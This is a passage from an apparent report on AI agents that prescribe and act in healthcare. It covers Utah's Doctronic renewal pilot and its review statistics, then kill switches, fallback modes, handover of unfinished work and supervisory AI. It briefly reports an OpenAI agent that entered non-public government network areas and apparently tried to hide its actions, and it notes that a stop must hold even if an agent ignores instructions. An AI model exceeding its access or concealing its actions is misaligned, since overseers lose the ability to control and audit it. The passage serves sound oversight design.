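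The state approved two other pilots at the same time, one for prescription refills and one for pelvic floor therapy plans, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Vaidya (2026) reports in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* that all three pilots could eventually provide medicines or care plans without human review.

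Doctronic has moved more slowly than it hoped. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company expected to switch soon to fully automated refills. In August, seven months after launch, the pilot was still in its first phase, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Either fewer than 250 patients had gone through the system or the state had kept full review in place beyond the first 250. The original 12-month agreement ended on 24 October, so the pilot could continue after that only under an extension or a new agreement.

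When Nolla's pilot launched in October, doctors still had to review every case, according to WBAP's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026). Doctronic and Nolla were therefore probably both still in their first stage in December. Legion's progress is less clear, because the Department of Commerce describes the pilot's thresholds but not how far Legion has got.

Accounts of Doctronic's second phase also conflict. Under the agreement, physicians review every renewal for 1,000 patients, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check a 10% sample. The state's AI office can change the plan in writing. Reviewing only a tenth of renewals would remove most of the evidence the second phase is supposed to produce, just when the agent first acts without approval.

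### Results from the first five months

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarises the data Utah published in May on Doctronic's first five months. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician, for instance because the patient needed new blood tests. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the rest. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious. For every 100 requests, this works out roughly as follows.

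| Agent's decision | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal (72) | 66 | 6 needed more information |
| Escalated to a physician (28) | 19 | 9 didn't need escalation |

Concordance, the share of cases in which the reviewing clinician agrees with the AI, was therefore about 85% overall. One kind of disagreement, an unnecessary escalation, takes up a physician's time and may delay the patient's medicine. The other, a renewal that should have waited for a blood test, could injure the patient once nobody checks renewals beforehand.

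The disagreements seem to have been mild. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said in a status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that the reported cases ranged from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". Doctronic had rated these cases itself, using a published scale. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. An outside red team, which deliberately tried to make the system fail, found potential vulnerabilities to adversarial use. The office concluded that the pilot's safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops prevented the agent from authorising controlled drugs.

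These results come from a small number of cases, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has since started an independent review. Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the state also announced outside evaluators when it launched the new pilots in October.

The lack of reported incidents is only mildly reassuring. The agreement requires Doctronic to report harm that it "becomes aware" of, but a patient who has a bleed may go to an emergency department where the staff have never heard of the pilot. Routinely contacting patients a month after each renewal would reveal more.

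The state also had little evidence of benefit. People had praised the service for running around the clock, supporting several languages and answering immediately, but the office planned to measure most outcomes in later phases. The first phase can't show how much physician time the agent saves, because a physician still reviews every case.

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, but the AI office said it welcomed overcaution in a new system and wasn't rushing to reduce it. Tuning is a reasonable response to nine needless escalations in every 100 requests, but it weakens the earlier evidence, because the physicians would have reviewed a more cautious version of the agent. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, warns that once customers have accepted an AI system, its vendor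 may change it significantly with less scrutiny than it faced at the start. A company that loosens its agent's rules should have to repeat at least part of the first phase.

### Agreement and accuracy

High concordance doesn't prove that an agent is right, because a physician can agree with it when both lack the same fact. Doctronic's reviewers judged each renewal on the information the agent had gathered. If the agent never asked the woman for her blood pressure readings, a physician who read the interview might also approve her usual dose, and the state would then record a mistake as an agreement.

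Agreement can also be high simply because most requests are routine. If a physician approves 95% of renewals, an agent that approves every request without reading it will agree with that physician 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Doctronic's agent approved 72% of requests. Physicians would have approved about 74%, counting requests for more information as not approving. Two reviewers who approved requests at random at these rates would agree about 61% of the time. The observed agreement was 85%, which gives a kappa of about 0.6, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

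Whether 0.6 is good depends on how well physicians agree with each other. They disagree about renewals too. For example, one may want a blood test from the past six months, while another accepts one from last year. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the medical licensing board, reports that clinicians agreed with the agent as often as they agreed with each other. This finding is much more useful than the 91% alone, but the slides give no figures for it. It also shows only that the agent's decisions resemble a typical physician's, including any mistakes that physicians commonly make.

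A second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned, and usually thought the extra information unnecessary. At least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of the agent's recommended renewals. This figure is hard to interpret because the second review could only raise the agent's score. If second physicians had also checked the 91% that the first had accepted, they would probably have questioned some of those. Both physicians had doubts about the remaining 3%. At 10,000 renewals a month, that would be 300 prescriptions that neither would have issued without more information.

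The same problem affects Legion's pass marks. Suppose two physicians would agree on 95% of renewals. An agent as good as either of them would have about a 1 in 200 chance of having four or fewer disagreements in 250 reviews. It could pass by escalating every doubtful case, which would be safe but save less physician time. It could also pass if its reviewers became more willing to agree, which would defeat the purpose of the test. Doctronic's agent would have failed, since 91% agreement means more than 20 disagreements in 250 reviews.

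A fairer test would have physicians decide some cases with access to the patient's full record but without seeing the agent's answer. A panel could then settle the disagreements without knowing which decision came from the agent. Planting cases with known errors would directly measure how many errors reviewers catch. All of this is possible while a physician still approves every renewal.

### What the review stages can miss

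Even if physicians found no serious errors in the first phase's 250 cases, they could not rule out rare ones. If a share *p* of the agent's renewals contains a serious error, the chance of finding none in 250 cases is (1 − *p*)²⁵⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ 250, or 1.2% (one in 83). This is the 95% upper limit on the error rate, and the approximation is called the rule of three. If the next 1,000 patients were also free of serious errors, the limit would fall to 0.24%. For Nolla, the limit would be 3% after 100 patients without a serious error and 0.5% after 600.

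These limits hold only if reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only a third, as in the experiments with faulty AI drafts, 250 cases with no recorded error would be compatible with a true rate of serious errors of about 3.6%.

The 250 patients also have to cover a formulary of about 190 drugs. Physicians might see dozens of requests for statins and none for a riskier drug that few people take. A drug that accounts for one request in 250 has a 37% chance of not appearing in the first 250 requests. The state could set a minimum number of reviewed cases for each group of drugs and keep requiring approval for a group until it reaches that number.

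A different weakness of sampling is that it can miss rare errors. Suppose the agent issues 10,000 renewals a month in the third phase, and ten contain a serious error. If physicians review a random share *s*, the chance that they see at least one of the ten is 1 − (1 − *s*)¹⁰. The last column of the table assumes that a physician who sees an error has a one-in-three chance of recognising it.

| Share reviewed | Reviews a month | Chance of seeing at least one error | Chance of recognising at least one |
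|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 40% | 15% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 65% | 29% |
| 25% | 2,500 | 94% | 58% |

A 5% sample will therefore miss all ten errors in most months. If the fault continues, the chance of seeing at least one case rises to 79% over three months, but by then 30 patients have received a faulty prescription. Finding one case can still help the other patients, because Doctronic has to log every decision and can search for others affected once physicians recognise the fault.

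Physicians could review a quarter of the renewals and still have less than half their workload from the first phase. At the current rate, the agent would escalate 28 of every 100 requests to a physician. Reviewing a 5% sample of the renewals would add about four cases, a 10% sample about seven, and a 25% sample 18, for a total of 46. The company could save the most physician time by reducing escalations. Halving them would save 14 cases per 100 requests, several times as many as halving the sample. The state should therefore watch the escalation rate closely, since a sudden fall could mean either a better agent or a less careful one.

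Physicians could also make better use of the same number of reviews by focusing on higher-risk drugs. If all ten errors were among 1,000 renewals of these drugs, a random sample of 500, the same number as in a 5% sample of all renewals, would almost certainly include at least one. But this would miss problems with drugs that nobody considered risky, so some reviews should still be drawn at random from all renewals.

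### The licensing board's objections

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for the Doctronic pilot's immediate suspension. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had heard about the agreement only after the service was live. It argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. Without this, it wrote, patients could spend months or years on outdated or inadequate treatment. For the woman on lisinopril, an automatic renewal could prolong a dose that isn't working, but nobody had changed that dose in the past year under ordinary care either.

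The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials said that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician reviewed every renewal. They said several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and many of its safeguards came from their suggestions. They also objected that the board should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting. The board then held a public vote on 21 May, and the members present unanimously ratified the letter, including two who hadn't signed it, according to minutes from the Utah Medical Board (2026).

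The state's answer was reasonable for the first phase, but the board was mainly worried about refills without a clinician's judgement, which the later phases would allow. The assurance that a physician reviews every refill no longer applies once the pilot succeeds. The state said Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety before moving to a later phase, but without a published pass mark, outsiders can't tell what would count as failure.

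The board's complaint about consultation also had some merit. Perrone reports that none of the five AI specialists who oversee the programme is a doctor. Outside medical reviewers can advise on a plan, but they lack the licensing board's standing with the profession and its public duty to protect patients. The state has since set up a joint working group with the board and asked it to help assess about 40 new proposals.

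Other organisations supported the board. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, backed its call for a suspension. In a letter to the board in June, the ACP argued that concordance alone can't show that an agent is safe to work independently. It said physicians should stay involved, partly because they had wanted more information about some of the renewals the agent approved. It urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals unless independently validated evidence showed they were safe. The ACP wanted that evidence to cover different groups of patients and to show whether the agent misses important problems, as well as how often it agrees with a physician.

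The ACP's demand is reasonable, but no trial can fully show how an agent performs without prior approval until the agent has issued some prescriptions that way. A second phase in which physicians check every renewal within hours would be a cautious way to find out. Most of the other evidence the ACP wants could come from the first phase, if independent physicians did the reviews and the state published the results by drug and patient group. Those results would give the state a much better basis for deciding whether to start the second phase.

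Some critics accept AI prescribing in principle. Eric Bressman, who supports licensing, told Perrone that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to something that isn't human. He and other experts want AI to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors.

### Whether the agent should see the patient's record

Another dispute concerns what the agent knows. Surescripts can show that the woman collected her lisinopril every month, but not that her last blood test found high potassium or that a hospital told her to stop taking it. In a memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) considered three options:

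- **A:** The agent may renew a drug only if it can retrieve the patient's health record, or if the patient agrees to a free video appointment on the first or second visit.
- **B:** The agent must recommend one of these steps, but patients can decline and give a reason.
- **C:** The pilot continues with no new condition.

The office recommended B, arguing that ordinary renewals often rely on limited information too. A covering doctor may approve a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests, and telehealth doctors often can't see a patient's earlier records. Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without the prescriber's approval, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. The office also worried about access, citing an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider.

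These comparisons are useful, but the office admits that they don't fully justify the pilot. A pharmacist may know the customer, and an emergency doctor can examine the patient. The pilot also covers long-term treatment, where past results matter most. The physicians who questioned Doctronic's renewals wanted information such as laboratory results, which a fuller record might have provided.

The drug list attached to the agreement doesn't support the office's main argument against option A, which is that the formulary already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The list includes lisinopril, spironolactone, metformin and levothyroxine, and doctors normally order blood tests for patients taking any of these drugs. The memorandum mentions kidney tests as relevant to metformin and some blood-pressure drugs. The access argument is also weaker than it looks, because under option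 A a patient with no records could have a free appointment instead, and only patients who declined the appointment or couldn't attend it would lose access.

The same memorandum proposed stricter rules for individual drugs after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns. It called for removing flecainide and similar heart-rhythm drugs. Patients on apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel would have to answer questions about bleeding, new interacting drugs and planned procedures before each refill, and any "yes" would send the case to a physician. They would also need current laboratory results, a physician visit at about 90 days and another review twice a year. The agent could never renew a short course of steroids, and patients on long-term prednisone would see a physician at 60 days and then every quarter. Chlorthalidone, a diuretic, would require a blood test within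 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at 90 days.

The state has acted on at least some of this. Its presentation to the licensing board lists one drug removed from the formulary, clearer procedures for certain other drugs, and stronger requirements for records and continuity of care. It also lists changes to the liability provisions in Doctronic's terms and conditions. The removed drug was presumably flecainide. Fierce Healthcare counted 191 drugs on the formulary in August.

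These drug-specific rules are a better model than any of the three options. They require information where its absence could cause harm, without making someone renewing an antihistamine provide a full medical history. But they don't go far enough, because the memorandum requires a blood test for chlorthalidone, which can lower potassium, and sets no equivalent rule for lisinopril or spironolactone. Both can raise potassium to dangerous levels, especially together or in people with kidney disease. Renewals of either drug should be blocked unless the patient has recent potassium and kidney test results.

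## Stopping, overriding and undoing an agent's actions

The later phases of Utah's program would let Doctronic's agent send prescription renewals to pharmacies before a physician has seen them, so physicians would discover some mistakes only after the pharmacy had the prescription. They would then have to cancel the renewal and, if the fault could recur, stop the agent. An override is a human decision that replaces or cancels one of the agent's actions. A kill switch stops the agent from acting, whether for one patient, one site or every user. Neither undoes what has already happened to a patient, and stopping an agent can leave other patients halfway through a change in treatment.

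### From one order to every customer

The table lists five controls, from the narrowest to the widest. The division of authority is reasonable, but no standard requires it. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) found no widely adopted procedures for keeping patients safe when hospitals use clinical AI. It recommends naming the person who makes the final safety decisions for each tool before it goes live.

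| Control | Who might use it | What it does | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancel one order | Treating clinician or pharmacist | Deletes a pended order or sends the pharmacy a cancellation | Doses already taken, and any older prescription that the order replaced |
| Pause for one patient | Clinician, nurse or the patient | Blocks the agent's actions on that patient's record | Tests and messages the agent was due to handle |
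| Withdraw one permission | The agent's clinical owner or the chief pharmacist | Removes one tool, such as prescribing | Earlier prescriptions, and other routes to the same result |
| Stop at one hospital | Senior clinician or IT manager on call | Revokes the agent's credentials and blocks its writes to the record | Unfinished work for every patient at once |
| Stop for every customer | The vendor or the supplier of its model | Shuts the service down or restores an earlier version | Finding the affected patients, which falls to each hospital |

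Suppose the agent doubles the woman's lisinopril to 20 milligrams, and her doctor then remembers that she nearly fainted on a higher dose years ago. If the order is still pended, the doctor deletes it. If it has gone to the pharmacy, the record system can send an electronic cancellation, which the pharmacy's software has to match to the right prescription. If she has already collected the tablets, someone has to phone her. The doctor also has to check whether the agent cancelled her old 10-milligram prescription when it ordered the new one. If so, cancelling the new order leaves her without treatment.

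Electronic cancellation of prescriptions has improved, but it still sometimes fails. Allen and Sequist (2012) followed about 84,000 drugs that doctors at a Massachusetts practice had discontinued in the record, and found that pharmacies later dispensed 1.5% of them. After an academic health system began sending automatic cancellation messages, the share of discontinued prescriptions that were also discontinued in pharmacy software rose from 34% to 93% (Watterson et al., 2021).

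Pausing the agent for one patient makes sense when her case has become unusual, for instance because she is pregnant or has just left hospital. The pause has to cover actions the agent has already scheduled, such as a message due next Tuesday, as well as new ones. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* (Liu and Liu, 2026) argues that patients should also be able to withdraw their permission, and to do so without relying on the agent.

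Withdrawing one permission lets a hospital keep using the rest of the agent. Liu and Liu propose four settings: full delegated authority, restricted authority, recommendations only, and human control. A hospital that finds errors in the agent's prescriptions could limit it to recommending them and still let it summarise charts. But the hospital has to consider what the agent can still do with its remaining permissions. An agent that can't prescribe a 20-milligram dose could still message a patient telling her to take two of her 10-milligram tablets.

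A stop must work even if the agent ignores instructions, so a hospital has to cut off the agent's access. Disabling its account may not be enough, because software often uses access tokens, temporary passes that can remain valid for minutes or hours after the account is disabled. The record system should therefore also reject anything the agent tries to write, and IT staff should cancel its scheduled jobs. If the agent also works in other companies' applications, staff have to repeat these steps in each one.

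A hospital can't stop an agent it doesn't know about. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports a survey of 250 health security and AI officials, conducted for the digital security vendor Imprivata, in which 72% said that AI tools or agents were going into use without formal IT approval. Bettelheim also describes a 2024 case in which an Otter transcription agent joined a meeting of doctors in Ontario through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed their discussion of seven patients and emailed a summary to 65 people, some of whom no longer worked at the hospital. Removing the agent afterwards could not recall the emails. Joyce and colleagues recommend a searchable inventory of every clinical AI tool that names the person accountable for each one.

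Only the vendor can stop an agent everywhere at once, but hospitals need their own off switch in case the vendor is slow or disagrees. In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, Tanner (2026) reports that Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, describes a "standoff" between health systems and leading AI companies over who will control agents and be accountable for them. A legal duty to provide a stop control, like the EU's for high-risk systems, doesn't settle who should be on call to use it.

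Even a fast central stop can leave a lot of repair work. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike withdrew a faulty software update after 78 minutes. By then the update had disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, including many in hospitals, and staff had to restore large numbers of them by hand. If a clinical agent failed in a similar way, each hospital would have to search its own records for the patients affected. The vendor can make this search much easier by labelling every action with the version of the agent that took it.

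Hospitals should generally let more people stop an agent than restart it. A nurse who mistakenly pauses repeat prescriptions for an hour will delay some tablets, but few patients will run out. Restarting a faulty agent too early exposes everyone to the fault again. Liu and Liu would restore an agent's authority only after a clinician has explicitly approved it, for a defined scope and period. The case for letting more people stop an agent is weaker for tasks where an interruption is itself dangerous, and there the hospital needs a fallback before it gives them that power.

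### Limits that apply before anything goes wrong

A permitted-action list specifies what an agent may do, and software outside the agent refuses everything else. UCHealth in Colorado gives its agents no access to ordering, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Kill switches, guardrails* (2026). Withholding access is the most reliable limit, because an agent with no connection to the pharmacy can't send a wrong prescription, however badly it reasons. The hospital also gives up any benefit of letting the agent prescribe.

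Dose and drug limits narrow what an agent can prescribe. Besides requiring a recent potassium result, the record system could refuse any increase above 20 milligrams or a second increase within four weeks. These rules catch large and obvious errors. They would not catch an increase from 10 to 20 milligrams in a patient who faints on the higher dose, unless someone had recorded the fainting as a reason to avoid that dose.

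Several writers suggest setting permissions by how easily people can undo an action. Hughes (2026), in *Healthcare AI Governance*, proposes access controls based on reversibility instead of tiers based only on data sensitivity. *Ethical issues in multi-agent AI systems for healthcare*, a review by Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), lists reversible actions and human approval for critical tasks among the proposed safeguards.

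Liu and Liu object that an action can be reversible in principle while the patient's situation is not. They imagine a patient on a stable dose of warfarin who is travelling when a blood test falls due. The agent moves the test, continues the usual dose, tells the patient that the last result was fine, and closes the task. Each step is defensible and anyone could reverse it. But closing the task may have deleted the only reminder, so nobody realises there is anything to reverse. A patient with an unnoticed fault in their care can be in more danger than one who has had an irreversible treatment and is under close observation.

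Liu and Liu ask how much opportunity remains to correct the patient's care, which they call the recovery margin. It depends on whether the patient's body can still respond to treatment, whether staff can reach the patient in time, and whether the information is good enough to show what is wrong. If the margin fell below a set point, the agent would automatically lose the relevant permissions until a clinician had reviewed the case. The proposal is sensible, but they acknowledge that nobody has validated the measures or the cut-offs.

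If the agent's prescriptions wait four hours before going to the pharmacy, a hospital that discovers a fault can cancel all those still waiting. The delay does no harm to a patient who still has a week of tablets, but four hours is far too long for someone who needs antibiotics for sepsis. Where the treatment can wait, the hospital should use the time to run checks or read a sample of the prescriptions.

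An agent's authority can also be set to expire. Sean Kelly, Imprivata's chief medical officer, told Bettelheim that hospitals should consider credentials that let an agent do a task only for a specified time. The same limit could apply to the agent's whole role. For example, its right to prescribe could end every Friday unless a clinician renewed it after reading that week's audit. Many trains similarly brake if the driver stops responding. The protection depends on the clinician reading the audit before renewing. Authority also has to expire when staff can take over the work, so midnight on a public holiday would be a poor time.

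### How many faulty actions get through

A simple sum estimates how many faulty actions an agent takes before somebody stops it:

faulty actions = actions per hour × fault rate × hours until stopped

Suppose a large service's agent takes 600 actions an hour and a new fault affects 1% of them, or six an hour. If staff need four hours to notice the fault and 15 minutes to stop the agent, it takes about 26 faulty actions (6 × 4.25). If they need 30 days to notice, it takes more than 4,300, and the 15 minutes make little difference. The table shows how different measures would change these figures.

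| Measure | Faulty actions if staff notice after 4 hours | Faulty actions if staff notice after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to stop, no other limits | 26 | 4,322 |
| Instant stop | 24 | 4,320 |
| New version handles only a tenth of cases at first | 3 | 432 |
| Four-hour delay before release, with the queue cancelled at the stop | 2 | 4,298 |
| Authority expires weekly, and the renewal audit finds the fault | 26 | 1,008 at most |

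Replacing a 15-minute stop with an instant one prevents only one or two faulty actions, whether staff notice the fault within hours or it lasts a month. The delay works extremely well against the short fault and does almost nothing about the long one. Starting a new version on a tenth of cases helps with both, although a rare fault may take longer to show up when fewer patients are exposed.

Detecting a fault sooner would usually do more good than shutting the agent down faster. If clinicians read 300 of the day's 14,400 actions at random and recognised a third of the faulty ones they saw, they would have about a 63% chance of finding the fault in one day and a 95% chance within three days. After three days the agent would have taken 432 faulty actions, a tenth of the monthly figure. Reading 300 actions a day is a lot of work, but the hospital could reduce it by concentrating the checks on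 the days after each update.

Being able to stop an agent quickly matters more when the fault is obvious. If the agent starts sending prescriptions to the wrong patients, pharmacists may phone within ten minutes, but if it then takes an hour to find someone with the authority to stop it, the exposure will be seven times as long. Staff usually spend that hour deciding whether to stop the agent, so a hospital can save most of it by agreeing the criteria in advance. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends written grounds for suspending a system in a clinical study, such as a confirmed adverse event or performance below a set threshold. Joyce and colleagues similarly want safety thresholds to trigger a plan that staff have already agreed.

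The calculation leaves out the work of undoing the faulty actions. If electronic cancellation worked for 93% of prescriptions, as in the health system that Watterson and colleagues studied, about two of the 26 would remain active at the pharmacy. After a month of faulty prescriptions, about 300 would remain active, and many patients would already have taken the drugs.

### Leaving patients in a safe state

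Stopping an agent halfway through a dose adjustment can do harm. Suppose it doubled the woman's lisinopril on Monday and planned to arrange a blood test two weeks later. If the hospital shuts it down on Wednesday, she keeps taking the higher dose, but nobody arranges the test that would show whether it is raising her potassium. The danger is greater with some other treatments. Patients who have taken prednisone for months need to reduce it gradually so their bodies have time to resume making their own steroid hormones. If an agent were issuing a smaller dose each week, stopping it could leave the patient without tablets and at risk of collapse.

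A safe state is one in which a patient can safely be left when an agent stops, and it depends on the treatment. The woman can probably stay on her new dose if a nurse takes over the blood test. The patient on prednisone needs a supply of tablets and a clinician to keep reducing the dose. If an agent has cancelled one drug and not yet ordered its replacement, restoring the old one will often be safest. A hospital can't work this out for thousands of patients during an emergency, so the agent should not start a multi-step treatment until the record contains a plan for stopping partway.

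The best worked example is automated insulin delivery, in which a sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, an algorithm calculates how much insulin the person needs, and a pump delivers it. This is a closed-loop system, which adjusts its output in response to a sensor. Lenz explains in *Keeping the Patient in the Loop* that when the sensor measures something in the body, the patient becomes part of the loop and clinicians have less to do, which brings new risks.

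The algorithm controlling an insulin pump can't work safely if the glucose sensor fails, so the system returns to a modest background rate that doesn't depend on current readings. Switching off the pump would be dangerous because pumps use rapid-acting insulin, and a person with type 1 diabetes can become seriously ill within hours of losing the supply. Continuing at the last rate is also risky. If the algorithm had just increased the insulin after a large meal, the same rate could cause a dangerous fall in glucose overnight. When Omnipod 5, a tubeless pump system, has had no readings for about 20 minutes, it uses whichever background rate is lower, the one its algorithm has learned or the one programmed for manual use.

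Regulators use the term "fallback mode" for the state a device enters when it detects a fault and stops closed-loop control, according to RegDesk's summary of FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023). The FDA document makes non-binding recommendations on the design, testing and labelling of closed-loop devices. An international standard, IEC 60601-1-10, covers how manufacturers develop the controllers. American rules for the controllers in automated insulin systems go further and require manufacturers to show that treatment stays safe when the connection to the pump fails, for example because the pump returns to a preset rate.

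There is also trial evidence that a brief automatic stop can protect patients. Bergenstal and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 247 people with type 1 diabetes to use insulin pumps with or without a feature that suspended insulin for up to two hours when glucose fell too low. Over three months, exposure to low glucose at night, a measure combining depth and duration, was 37.5% lower with the feature, and average glucose control didn't get worse. The pump resumed delivery after two hours even if nobody responded, so the stop could not leave patients without insulin for long.

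A clinical agent could copy much of this design. Clinicians would choose the fallback before treatment starts, simple software would carry it out without the language model, and the system would alert someone that it had happened. A stop can also be selective. Holding a magnet over most implanted defibrillators, which shock the heart out of dangerous rhythms, suspends the shocks but leaves the pacemaker function running. *Beyond Terminator Narratives* (Modi, 2026) presents these devices as a model for clinical agents because clinicians set the devices' limits in advance, can override them, and can review what they did.

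The comparison with insulin pumps is limited, though, because a pump controls one drug and its user is present, trained and able to operate it manually. An agent may manage hundreds of drugs for people who don't know it has stopped. The agent's fallback therefore has to include a person who knows about the patient and has time to act.

### Handing over unfinished work

When an agent stops, staff need a list of what it had started. Liu and Liu call this an obligation ledger, which records each required action, its deadline and the person accountable for it. A patient's entry might read "potassium and kidney test by 14 March, practice nurse responsible, phone her daughter if there is no reply". The task stays open until somebody reviews the result, or an authorised person cancels the task and gives a reason. Booking the test or sending a reminder doesn't close it.

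The hospital should store this list outside the agent, since the agent may be unavailable or wrong when staff need it. The list also has to survive updates and a change of vendor. The hospital should protect its logs similarly. Bettelheim cites a Cloud Security Alliance account of an OpenAI agent that entered non-public parts of an Australian government network this summer and appeared to try to hide what it had done.

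Liu and Liu apply the idea to their patient on warfarin. As the test deadline approaches with nothing confirmed, software outside the agent restricts its authority. The agent can still contact the patient and track the test, but it can no longer postpone the test or change the dose. The patient isn't told to stop taking warfarin. The case goes to the anticoagulation clinic, and then to a backup service if nobody accepts it in time. Acknowledging an alert doesn't complete the handover, which requires a clinician to understand what happened and accept responsibility for what remains.

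The contents of the handover are based on I-PASS, a format hospitals already use for handovers between doctors. It covers how ill the patient is, a summary of the case, a list of actions and what might go wrong, and the person taking over then summarizes what they have been told. Starmer and colleagues (2014) found that medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30% after nine hospitals introduced I-PASS along with training. In those handovers, both doctors had been caring for patients in the usual way, whereas a clinician taking over from an agent may never have seen the patient, and the agent may have written some of the notes.

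Unfinished work will build up even when nobody shuts an agent down. Liu and Liu cite PhysicianBench, a test of 100 long tasks in health records, in which the best agent completed 46%. Newer models may do better, but a hospital should expect to take over tasks regularly.

A hospital may be unable to use its kill switch safely unless it has enough staff to take over the agent's work. If the agent takes 600 actions an hour and a person needs two minutes for each, replacing it takes 20 people. If only a tenth of the actions are urgent, two people can handle those while the rest wait. A hospital that has moved those two people to other jobs will hesitate to stop the agent even when it suspects a fault. The replacements also need to stay in practice, because someone who last adjusted a warfarin dose three years ago will be slow and may make mistakes.

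For *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 physicians and nurses in Germany. The interviewees expected agents to reduce routine paperwork but add monitoring, checking and the handling of exceptions. They also thought that human control would depend on how their organisations arranged the work. Liu and Liu conclude that if an agent passes more cases to clinicians than they can handle, the hospital should give the agent less to do or add staff, and should not turn down the safety triggers.

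### What hospitals have built and tested

Some American health systems say they have kill switches, mostly for agents with little clinical authority. In *Kill switches, guardrails*, UCHealth's Richard Zane describes an "immediate kill switch" along with full audit logs, live performance dashboards and strict permissions. UCHealth uses its agents for documentation, patient flow, billing and scheduling. New agents can start in a shadow mode, where their output has no effect, and gain autonomy as they prove accurate. Clinicians still sign every order, so UCHealth has not had to stop an agent halfway through adjusting a patient's drugs.

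Some health system leaders, including Hasan Ahmad of Parkview Health, say they now design a tool's kill switch before launch (Bruce, 2026, *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems*). Joyce and colleagues recommend also preparing a substitute workflow before launch, so that care continues when the tool goes offline.

Kathy Azeez-Narain, a leader at Hoag Health System in California, which had not deployed agents by the spring, said that the infrastructure for overseeing them responsibly "doesn't broadly exist yet". *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026) makes a similar point about academic medical centres, most of which designed their governance for AI that advises rather than acts. A committee used to checking the accuracy of a model's predictions may never have considered who can revoke an agent's credentials outside working hours.

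Switching off a tool also becomes harder once staff rely on it. Umberto Tachinardi, the digital chief at UC Health in Cincinnati (a different organisation from UCHealth), says that a pilot can be ended, but that things "change dramatically" when it goes into production. He cites cost and liability for data in Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems can’t easily ‘turn off’ gen AI after production*, which also lists long-term contracts. These obstacles to abandoning a product needn't prevent an emergency pause. But a hospital that would still have to pay for an agent, and has no other way to do its work, has a strong incentive to keep it running.

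Nobody appears to have published a timed drill of a clinical agent's kill switch, so it is unclear how long these controls take to work or how many unfinished tasks staff would miss. The closest evidence comes from failures of ordinary record systems, for which hospitals already have backup procedures. Larsen and colleagues (2018) found 76 safety reports linked to such downtime. In 46% of them, staff had no backup procedures or had not followed them, and in only 28%, staff had carried them out successfully. These figures show that having a written plan doesn't mean staff can use it, but they don't show how often backups fail, because safety reports over-represent occasions when something went wrong.

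Liu and Liu propose a more demanding test for agents. Researchers would interrupt an agent at random moments, and when the patient's recovery margin was low, and ask a clinician to take over. Only some of the clinicians would already know the case. Some would have only the health record, while others would also get the agent's raw history or a structured handover. Researchers would measure how long each clinician took to accept responsibility, which outstanding tasks they noticed, and how good their next decisions were.

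A hospital could run a simpler version now by stopping the agent in a test copy of the record system on a weekend evening, without warning the staff on call, and timing each step until a clinician has accepted every urgent task. It could also plant a few unfinished blood tests and count how many the clinician finds. A hospital that hasn't passed such a drill has little basis for assuming that it can safely stop an agent that is managing real patients' drugs.

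## Handing cases to a human, and AI that supervises AI

When a hospital stops an agent, clinicians take over all of its patients at once. In normal operation, the agent hands over one case at a time and keeps the rest. Handing over a single case is called escalation, and it largely determines which cases clinicians see. Doctronic's agent in Utah escalated 28% of requests. Escalation often depends on the agent detecting its own limits, so developers are also building supervisory agents, which are separate AI systems that monitor a clinical agent and can restrict or stop it.

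### What sends a case to a clinician

An escalation rule determines which cases the agent may finish and which it must hand over. The simplest rules use fixed triggers. For example, an agent that renews lisinopril might hand over any patient who has suicidal thoughts, whose pill bottle and pharmacy record show different doses, or who is pregnant, because the drug can harm a fetus. A hospital can test such rules in advance, and they apply regardless of the model's confidence.

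Some triggers still depend on the model. Ordinary software can compare two doses, but recognising suicidal thoughts in a remark like "I don't see the point of the tablets any more" takes interpretation. If the model misreads the remark, the case stays with the agent.

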